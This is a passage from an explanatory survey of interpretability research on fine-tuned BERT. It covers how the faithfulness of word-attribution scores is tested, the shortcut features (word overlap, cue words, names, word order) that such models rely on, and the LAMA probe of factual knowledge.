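| Method A | dull, lifeless | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Method B | dull, film | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

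The two methods get different comprehensiveness scores because "lifeless" keeps the probability high after method B's words are removed. Their sufficiency scores differ little, since "dull" is enough to produce a negative prediction in both cases.

The results depend on how many words the researcher removes, so Zaman and Belinkov averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. All their methods had an average comprehensiveness between 0.28 and 0.32. The standard deviation across methods was 0.01, compared with 0.25 on the translation test.

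Researchers still rank new methods this way. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) removes words from BERT-base's input, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and reports that its method does best. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which compares BERT with ModernBERT, tests only the top-scoring word, either by removing it or by keeping it and removing the rest. It warns that faithfulness is hard to detect when a model does not rely on specific signals. In that case no one word matters much, and even accurate scores will look poor.

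Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the full text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to satisfy this condition, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically. Passing is therefore no evidence that they divided the total among the right words.

### Texts with holes

In an erasure test, the probability may fall because the altered input is strange, rather than because the removed words' information is lost. For example, "a and film" is unlike any review in the classifier's training data. This can also bias comparisons between methods, since a test that removes words may favour deletion scores even when both the test and the scores are responding to the strangeness of the altered text. Zaman and Belinkov suspect this bias because perturbation methods did relatively better on erasure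 than on translations.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found direct evidence of the problem in RoBERTa. When they masked every word, an ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse than one that always chose the most common label. Their statistical test also often classified partly masked texts as unlike the training data.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found less of a problem in a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2b, which predicts the next word. They called a text abnormal if its words were harder for the model to predict than those of 99% of the original sentences. Removing or replacing words in film reviews made at most 2.3% of texts abnormal for the fine-tuned model in the cases they highlight. For a version trained to follow general instructions, it made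 20% to almost 100% abnormal. Few altered texts might be abnormal for fine-tuned BERT too, but a model can still misclassify a text that is normal by this measure.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful only for a stated family of input changes, whose effects they must predict within a stated tolerance. Training must also have prepared the model for those changes. The paper argues that gradient methods don't meet the prediction requirement because they describe only tiny changes, and that perturbation methods make changes that training didn't prepare the model for.

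### Four ways to repair the test

Zhao and Aletras erase only part of each word. If a_i is the word's score on a scale from 0 to 1, they keep each number in its input vector with probability q and set the rest to zero:

q = a_i for sufficiency

q = 1 − a_i for comprehensiveness

A word with a score of 0.75 keeps about 576 of its 768 numbers in the sufficiency test and about 192 in the comprehensiveness test. This version uses the whole ranking, whereas ordinary erasure treats every word in the top group alike. The input is still unusual, because a vector with many of its numbers removed doesn't match any real word.

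To compare the tests, Zhao and Aletras counted how often a method's scores did better on each test than random scores for the same text. Across four datasets and three BERT-type models, partial erasure raised this share from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5, so even the improved tests barely distinguished real scores from random ones. Bad attribution methods could also explain the low figures, because the measure assumes that real scores are more faithful than random ones. DeepLIFT ranked best of five methods on partial comprehensiveness but nearly worst on the ordinary version.

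Partial erasure has its own bias. A method that gives every word a score of 0.9 keeps 90% of the text in the sufficiency test, so it may do well without distinguishing between words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. It tests the correction on models that predict the next word, not on BERT.

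A second fix, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring words from the training data and retrains the model, so that it is used to texts with missing words. But, as with CausaLM, the retrained model may rely on different clues from the original. Madsen and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computation and that the model can learn to infer the correct label from which words are missing.

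Their own solution is to include masked texts in fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch intact and, in the other half, mask a random share of each text's words, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on intact texts, and masked texts now usually passed as normal. They could then mask the top 10% of words, recalculate the scores, mask the next 10%, and so on. They recalculate because a word can become important once a redundant one is masked.

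One test compared each method's accuracy curve with the curve for masking random words. On short film reviews, the area between the curves was 51.6% for deletion, 31.8% for integrated gradients and 12.2% for the length of the gradient. Gradient times input did worse than random masking (−3.7%).

Much of deletion's lead came from the signs of its scores, which identify the words that support the prediction. Masking those words first can push the model towards the opposite label. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs, deletion fell to 16.6% and integrated gradients to 13.7%, close to the result for the gradient's length, which has no sign. The results apply only to models fine-tuned in this way, so a developer who wants to use the test has to adopt the training method too.

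Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid leaving gaps in the text by having a second language model rewrite the top-scoring words. The model starts with the top 10% and tries to reverse the prediction while keeping the text fluent. Each time it fails, it may change another 10%, up to half the text. The scoring method that requires the fewest changes counts as the most faithful.

On short film reviews, the fine-tuned Gemma model changed its prediction after edits to about 32% to 36% of the words when they were chosen by the length of the gradient. With integrated gradients, it took edits to 44% to 46% of the words, no better than random choice, although this version used only five steps and a baseline of zeros. On news articles, the methods hardly differed from random choice. The new words may also have caused a prediction to change. For example, inserting "brilliant" could make a review positive whether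 or not the word it replaced had mattered.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

None of these repairs supplies a correct answer to compare the scores with. Bastings and colleagues created one by training models on a shortcut of their own design. They used three types, each built from special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
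- **Token in context:** The same two tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** Both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The researchers started from three English datasets with two labels each. SST2 has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has full reviews about ten times as long, and the third has Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. To make an artificial example, they copied a text, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and set the label according to its rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

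They trained BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on each mixed dataset, then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts containing the shortcut, every BERT model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the other words were not enough to predict the answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one point.

With *k* tokens in the shortcut, the main measure was

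precision = (number of shortcut tokens among the *k* highest scores) / *k*

averaged over the test texts. A value of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method always found one token and missed the other. The table averages the precision over the three datasets, using a strong configuration of each method.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
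| BERT, length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, length of gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Gradient length, the simplest of the four methods, was nearly perfect on BERT. Its lowest result was 0.87, for the token in context on the long IMDB reviews. On the LSTM, it was the weakest of the four on average, while gradient times input did much better than it had on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT adds each layer's result to that layer's input, but they did not test this.

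Small choices in how the scores were computed changed the results a lot. Averaging the 768 gradient values instead of taking the length of the gradient vector lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancel. In the toxicity data, a user looking for the token in context would have had to read 70 or more words down the ranking by average to find both tokens, but only two words down the ranking by length.

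The results of integrated gradients depended on the baseline. On BERT, a [MASK] baseline mostly worked better than zeros, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped. The results also depended on whether the researchers explained the model's probability or the raw score used to calculate it. For a plain gradient, switching to the probability multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor, which should not change how the words rank. With integrated gradients, that factor changes along the path from the baseline to the input, so the ranking can change.

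LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues point out that the unknown-word token occurred in fine-tuning but [MASK] did not. The objection to strange inputs therefore applies to calculating scores as well as testing them.

This is the strongest evidence for any attribution method on BERT, but it comes from one training run per model and from shortcuts made of one or two conspicuous tokens. It doesn't cover shortcuts such as the overlap between two sentences, which have no single word to highlight. Madsen and colleagues object that results on altered data may not carry over to the model and dataset a developer cares about, especially since Bastings and colleagues found that a method's performance varies with both.

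*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) takes the same approach, inserting a shortcut into film reviews and comparing LIME and integrated gradients with a new method, HTA. Without the inserted shortcut, HTA gave the "10" in "Rating: 4/10" the highest score in one negative review. The "10" is a plausible shortcut, but confirming that the model used it would require changing the rating.

### When scores alone cannot predict behaviour

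*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's positive score can be no better than a guess for predicting whether increasing that feature would raise the output. The result covers a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The theorem covers methods whose scores are complete (they add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

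The problem already appears with one feature. Take two models, with input x = 1 and baseline x = 0:

f(x) = x²

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But their slopes at the input are 2 and −2, so a slight increase in *x* raises f and lowers g. The score reflects the total change from the baseline and doesn't show whether a slight increase in *x* would raise or lower the output.

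Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and differ elsewhere by just enough to receive the same score.

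The result holds only if the feature can vary continuously around its current value, the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and the possible models are varied enough to include the constructed pairs. If the user knows that the model is linear, for example, the last condition fails and the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues show that networks built from a common piecewise-linear unit are varied enough. BERT's units are smooth, so the formal condition does not carry over exactly, but smooth functions can also form such pairs, as x² and 4x − 3x² do.

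The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a trained model might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

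For sufficiently small changes, they prove that the plain gradient can always tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But replacing "boy" with "boys" is a jump from one vector to another, which the gradient at "boy" may not predict. The direct solution is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* per unit of the feature, and the user tries *n* random values within a distance δ. For one version of the problem, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is

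sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

with no false alarms. If the fraction is 0.1, 20 runs find the effect 88% of the time and 50 runs more than 99%. With words the question is often simpler still, since one run with "boys" measures the effect of that replacement.

Other impossibility results concern features that carry the same information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rely on different features, so one fixed ranking cannot be right for all of them. A ranking from one fine-tuned copy of BERT therefore may not apply to another.

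### What a user may infer from each result

Each test supports a different claim, and most of these claims are narrower than "the model used this word".

| Result | Reasonable inference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores match human highlights | People will find the explanation convincing | Whether the model relied on those words |
| High comprehensiveness, well above random words | The prediction depends on the top words as a group | Which of them mattered, and how much of the fall came from the holes |
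| Low sufficiency | The top words are enough for nearly the same probability | Whether other words would also have been enough |
| Good result after masked fine-tuning | The scores identify words this model needs | Whether an ordinary fine-tuned copy needs them |
| A fluent edit reverses the prediction | Changing those words can change the answer | Whether the old words or the new ones were responsible |
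| The method finds planted shortcuts | It can find similar tokens in a similar model | Whether it finds subtler patterns |

A developer looking for simple word shortcuts in a fine-tuned BERT classifier therefore has good reason to start with the length of the gradient. Suppose this method ranks "eastwood" first in a review. The developer can replace the name in turn with [MASK], the unknown-word token and several other names, and record the predicted probability each time. If the probability falls sharply every time, the drop is unlikely to be due to a strange input, and the model probably relied on the name for that review. If it falls only with [MASK], the token itself may have caused the drop. Repeating the replacements in other reviews would show whether the name has the same effect there.

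## Which input features decide fine-tuned BERT's answers

Fine-tuned copies of BERT often answer correctly because of simple features, such as how many words two sentences share. To test whether a copy relies on a feature, researchers build inputs on which that feature would lead to the wrong answer, or change something that should not matter, such as a person's name. These tests can show that a copy relies on a feature, but not why. At least for word overlap, BERT seems to have more grammatical knowledge than its answers reflect, and it could get most of its fine-tuning examples right without using that knowledge.

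### Word overlap between two sentences

In natural language inference, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, learn three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** A premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** A premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words.
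- **Constituent:** A premise implies any complete phrase or clause in its syntax tree.

To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong one on the other half. A model that relied entirely on the shortcuts would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, while guessing would score 50% on both. The table gives an example of each kind and the accuracy of BERT-base after fine-tuning on MNLI.

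| Shortcut | Pair where it is right | BERT | Pair where it is wrong | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95% | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99% | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4% |
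| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | 98% | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16% |

The same copy scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, so that score did not reveal the problem. Three older models without BERT's pretraining scored only 1% to 11% on the pairs where the shortcuts are wrong.

Some HANS sentences are difficult for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers were about as accurate when the premise implied the hypothesis (75%) as when it didn't (77%), so these shortcuts are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

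BERT followed the shortcuts inconsistently. It rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated a clause introduced by a word such as "if". But it always wrongly accepted hypotheses that repeated the main clause, such as concluding from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced.

### Differences between fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning starts the new output layer from random weights and presents the training examples in random order. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only these two things. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of its examples on average. But their accuracy on HANS pairs where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer ranged from 5% to 55%.

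| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

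The original HANS study tested a single copy of BERT, which scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Copies in the later study averaged 19%, with a low of 0%, so the original result understated BERT's usual performance on these sentences. BERT fails more consistently on passive sentences, where no copy scored above 4%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that did well on the lexical-overlap pairs and those that did badly were in separate regions of low training loss.

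An ordinary test set is of little help in choosing between such copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase task. The copies' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of similar examples. Most of the apparent differences between copies therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. Copies of BERT-large differed much more, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points.

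### Cue words in arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found shortcuts based on individual words. In their task, a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. For example, one claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

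BERT-large reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, only three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that it understood the arguments, since the task requires knowledge about the world that the text does not supply. They therefore looked for words that could give away the answer. A cue applies to a question if it occurs in only one of the two warrants, and they measured two quantities for each cue:

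productivity = share of applicable questions where the warrant with the cue is right

coverage = share of all questions to which the cue applies

The word "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% across the whole dataset. In the test set, however, its productivity was only 52%, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues, such as "is", "are" and "cannot", and BERT may have combined several of them.

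When BERT was given only the warrants, its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This calculation is weak because it compares the best runs of different models. The median score fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when they added the reason, and to 50.3% when they added the claim instead.

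Their second test is more convincing. They added a copy of every question with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right answer. A model that uses only the warrants chooses the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of the two questions right. On this balanced test set, BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its median was about 50%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair for these fine-tuned copies, which had only 1,210 original training examples, but it does not establish what BERT could learn from a larger dataset without the cues. Niven and Kao write that they trained on the original arguments, although they mention balanced training data in the caption to their results.

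### Names of people, companies and countries

Replacing one name with another of the same kind usually shouldn't change the answer to a language task. To test whether it changes a BERT-based model's predictions, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried 50 new names in each input in *What's in a Name?* (2020). They replaced every mention of the name and kept the gender of people's names the same. They recorded the score with the least favourable name for each input, the score with the most favourable one, and the share of inputs for which none of the names changed the prediction.

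| Task and type of name | Original score | Worst names | Best names | Unchanged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases, organisations | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Correcting grammar, people | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75.0% |
| Correcting grammar, countries | 47.9 | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference, people | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

The scores are F-scores. In one sentence about tourism, replacing "Greece" and "Bulgaria" with "Oman" and "Venezuela" made the model change a correct "relies" to "rely".

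The survey's claim that new names changed 85% of BERT's coreference predictions comes from this experiment. The figure makes the effect sound larger than it was, because each input was a long document with many groups of expressions to link, and a document counted as changed if any of 50 attempts produced one change. On average, a new name altered about two groups. Still, the 27-point difference between the best and worst names shows that BERT does not treat people's names as interchangeable.

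Replacing names affected question answering less. With ten replacement names per question, the model's score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9, possibly because the model could match the new name in the question to the same name in the text.

The researchers could not explain the instability. BERT did no better with company names that were common in the fine-tuning data, and the number of word pieces in a name did not significantly affect grammar correction. SpanBERT, a version trained to predict whole stretches of masked text, was almost as unstable on coreference. Names can carry information, such as a well-known politician's office, so some sensitivity to them may be reasonable.

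*Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) tested whether models recognise names from different countries as names. BERT's recall, the share of names it found, varied by country but stayed above 84%. BERT performed worst on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines.

### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much fine-tuned models depend on word order. They took examples that a model had classified correctly, half with each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. In a second test, they swapped two nouns, which usually keeps the sentence grammatical. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed correct, averaged over BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

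| GLUE task | After shuffling | After swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence acceptable English? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are these questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are these sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

If shuffling the words removed everything a model needed, 50% of its predictions would still be correct by chance. Accuracy fell to that level when the task was to judge whether a sentence was acceptable English, where the models rightly labelled almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable. On the other five tasks, they kept most of their original answers.

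Pham and colleagues looked for features that remain when the words of a text are shuffled. In film reviews, the word with the highest LIME score was often clearly positive or negative, and they estimate that the label of at least 60% of the reviews can be predicted from this word alone.

In RoBERTa, 15 attention heads were found to link similar words in a question and its answer, whatever their order. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on questions the model had originally answered correctly, while disabling 15 random heads left it at 97.0%. Kovaleva and colleagues had found heads in BERT that attend to repeated words, but the experiment with disabling these 15 heads applies only to RoBERTa.

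These results are hard to interpret because a shuffled sentence often has no correct label. A reader may be able to guess the original sentence from the shuffled words, in which case it is sensible for the model to keep its original answer. Word order may also repeat information that the words already give, so a model that uses both could keep its answer when the order is lost.

Swapping nouns avoids some of these problems. It rarely changes whether a film review is positive, but it is a more informative test for questions. One text described how a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme. With a confidence of 0.99, RoBERTa still classified this text as answering the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", in which the two names are swapped.

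### When only word order identifies the subject

The words in a sentence usually suggest who did what, whatever their order. A sentence containing "chef", "chopped" and "onion" is almost certainly about a chef chopping an onion. Only word order distinguishes it from "The onion chopped the chef". In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) probed BERT and GPT-2 for whether a noun was a subject or an object in such unusual sentences.

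In the early layers, the representations mostly reflected a word's usual role. In later layers, word order became crucial for nouns in unexpected roles. Shuffling ordinary sentences can therefore make BERT seem less sensitive to order than it is. However, this was a probing study, so it does not establish that BERT's predictions depend on these roles.

There is more direct evidence that pretrained BERT uses word order to predict missing words. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment by Ettinger in which shuffling the context reduced BERT's accuracy by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

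### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed word order from pretraining itself. They trained new models with RoBERTa's architecture on books and Wikipedia. They trained one model on normal text and another on the same sentences with every word moved to a different position. They trained a third on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words tend to occur together. They then fine-tuned each model on normal sentences.

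| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrases that depend on word order | 94.5% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Probe for the number of the subject | 85.1% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| Choosing the right verb form (no fine-tuning) | 91.2% | 59.0% | 65.4% |

On fine-tuning tasks scored by accuracy, the model pretrained on shuffled sentences averaged only 3.3 points lower than the normal one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

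The models could still learn about word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy on normal test sentences fell noticeably on all but two tasks. Some of the tasks therefore require word order, but a model can learn enough about it from the fine-tuning examples.

A probe identified the subject's number almost as accurately from the shuffled model as from the normal one. But in sentences with attractors, the shuffled model chose the verb form that matched the subject only slightly more often than chance (50%). On another agreement test, which used random substitute words, the two models scored about the same (68.1% and 68.7%), but the results varied by more than ten points between training runs.

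These results show what a model can achieve without learning word order in pretraining. Ordinary RoBERTa or BERT, which does learn word order, may still use it on tasks that another model can do without it.

### What makes a shortcut attractive

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) as showing that two things help to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will rely on, namely how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with probes, according to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), so probes may help to predict which of two competing features BERT will learn to use.

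Suppose word overlap is easier to extract than the grammatical relations between words. If both predict the right label in nearly every training example, a model that relies on overlap will make few errors in training. Only examples where overlap gives the wrong answer train it to use grammar.

MNLI contains few such examples. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support or contradict each HANS shortcut. Their counts overlap because every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. Subtracting the narrower categories from the broader ones gives separate counts, which the table shows alongside the results of the 100 fine-tuning runs.

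| Type of pair in MNLI | Support the shortcut | Contradict it | Share contradicting | BERT's mean accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap only | 884 | 189 | 17.6% | 28% |
| Subsequence but not constituent | 270 | 14 | 4.9% | 5% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% | 13% |

BERT was best at resisting the shortcut with the most counterexamples in MNLI. But three shortcuts are too few to establish a trend, and the HANS categories may also differ in difficulty. Of the 261 counterexamples to that shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so BERT could get these right with another shortcut, by treating the negation as a sign of contradiction.

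Training on more counterexamples can remove the problem, at least on similar sentences. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS and did not fall on MNLI. On a separate set of short comparisons, such as which of two animals is nastier, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. On longer comparisons, accuracy on such pairs rose only from 26% to 33%.

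The experiment did not determine how many counterexamples BERT needs. Tu and colleagues (2020) link pretrained models' success on such tests to their ability to generalise from a few counterexamples. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the answers' names during ModernBERT's training, the model became much less likely to follow a misleading name.

The amount of pretraining data also affects which features a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa on sentences where a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as "the" coming before "a", both predicted the label perfectly. RoBERTa learned to represent grammatical features early in pretraining but needed much more data before it preferred them to surface features.

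In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) reports that models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on shortcuts, with some exceptions, including RoBERTa-large. It also cautions that a better score on a new dataset does not prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too.

### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and undemanding tasks

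Suppose fine-tuned BERT predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT may be unable to tell the subject from the object, or it may encode the difference but not use it for this task. It may also be that the fine-tuning task never required the distinction. The last two explanations can both be true, because a task that doesn't require the distinction does little to train BERT to use it.

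McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacks the knowledge to tell subjects from objects. Goldberg had found that the same pretrained model usually matches a verb to its subject, and fine-tuning on the much smaller MNLI dataset is unlikely to have destroyed that ability. The 100 fine-tuning runs support this view, because some copies rejected up to 66% of the sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects, although all the copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples.

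In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues added most types of HANS pairs to the training data but left out the swapped pairs. They also left out a type of valid inference, such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager", which implies that the judges saw the athlete. BERT then rejected 100% of the swapped pairs, compared with 0% before, but accepted only 20% of these valid inferences. It may therefore have learned partly to reject a hypothesis when its words appeared in a different order in the premise.

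There is less reason to think BERT could apply the relevant knowledge to passive sentences. When all the passives in the extra training data had valid inferences, BERT accepted every invalid inference from a passive in the test. When they all had invalid inferences, it rejected every valid one. In both cases, it seems to have learned to give every passive the same label instead of working out who did what.

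Broader evidence suggests that tasks require little grammar. Shuffling the words leaves most answers unchanged on five GLUE tasks, and models pretrained on shuffled sentences lose little accuracy. Glavaš and Vulić gave models extra training on syntactic parsing before fine-tuning, which barely improved performance on language-understanding tasks. This suggests that either the models already had the syntax they needed or the tasks did not require more, but the result does not show which.

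*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports that adding a syntactic analysis to the input of BERT-type models improved accuracy on some HANS templates, such as "The managers next to the professors performed". It reduced accuracy on others that depended more on the meaning of particular words.

Training a model to notice word order can also make it rely more on word order in later tasks. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which they had swapped two words, then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. This made it roughly 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.2% on the smallest inference task and by less on most of the others. The original training had therefore left some useful word-order information unused.

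An undemanding task explains the results on names less convincingly. Coreference largely involves keeping track of people, and a model that learned to do this in general should not depend so much on their names.

Interventions on fine-tuned copies of BERT could help show whether a copy lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 copies, so researchers could compare one that accepts every swapped pair with one that rejects most of them. If probes identified the subject and object equally well in both copies, but switching these roles in the representations changed only the second copy's answers, the first copy would have the knowledge without using it.

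## Whether BERT's factual answers come from stored facts

BERT-base correctly completes "The native language of Jean Marais is [MASK]" with "French". It may have stored this fact about the actor during pretraining. But Jean is a typical French name, and "French" is the most common answer to native-language questions in the standard test of BERT's factual knowledge. A model with no stored facts about Marais could therefore give the same answer. When researchers control for names and common answers, BERT's scores fall considerably but stay well above zero. The best evidence that BERT stores facts comes from capital cities.

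### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a gap. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For most relations, the researchers wrote one template, inserted the subject and masked the object, which gives "Dante was born in [MASK]". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. They did not fine-tune BERT for the task, and every answer had to be a single token.

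The largest part of LAMA, called T-REx, covers 41 relations from the Wikidata database. The table shows the percentage of facts that BERT got right. The baseline always gives the most common answer for each relation in the test data.

| Type of relation | Facts | Baseline | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capital of) | 937 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many subjects share an answer (place of birth) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
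| Several answers are right (shares a border with) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All of T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

On another part of LAMA, BERT-large named the right place of birth for 16.1% of people but the right date of birth for only 1.4%, slightly below the baseline's 1.9%. It scored 19.2% on common-sense statements such as "Ravens can [MASK]".

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a system that extracts facts from text. They gave this system sentences known to express the facts and helped it match names, and it scored 33.8% on T-REx. They concluded that BERT-large holds a comparable amount of knowledge. They also argued that BERT's score is a lower limit on what it knows, because a different template might have produced more correct answers. But they warned that BERT might simply have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

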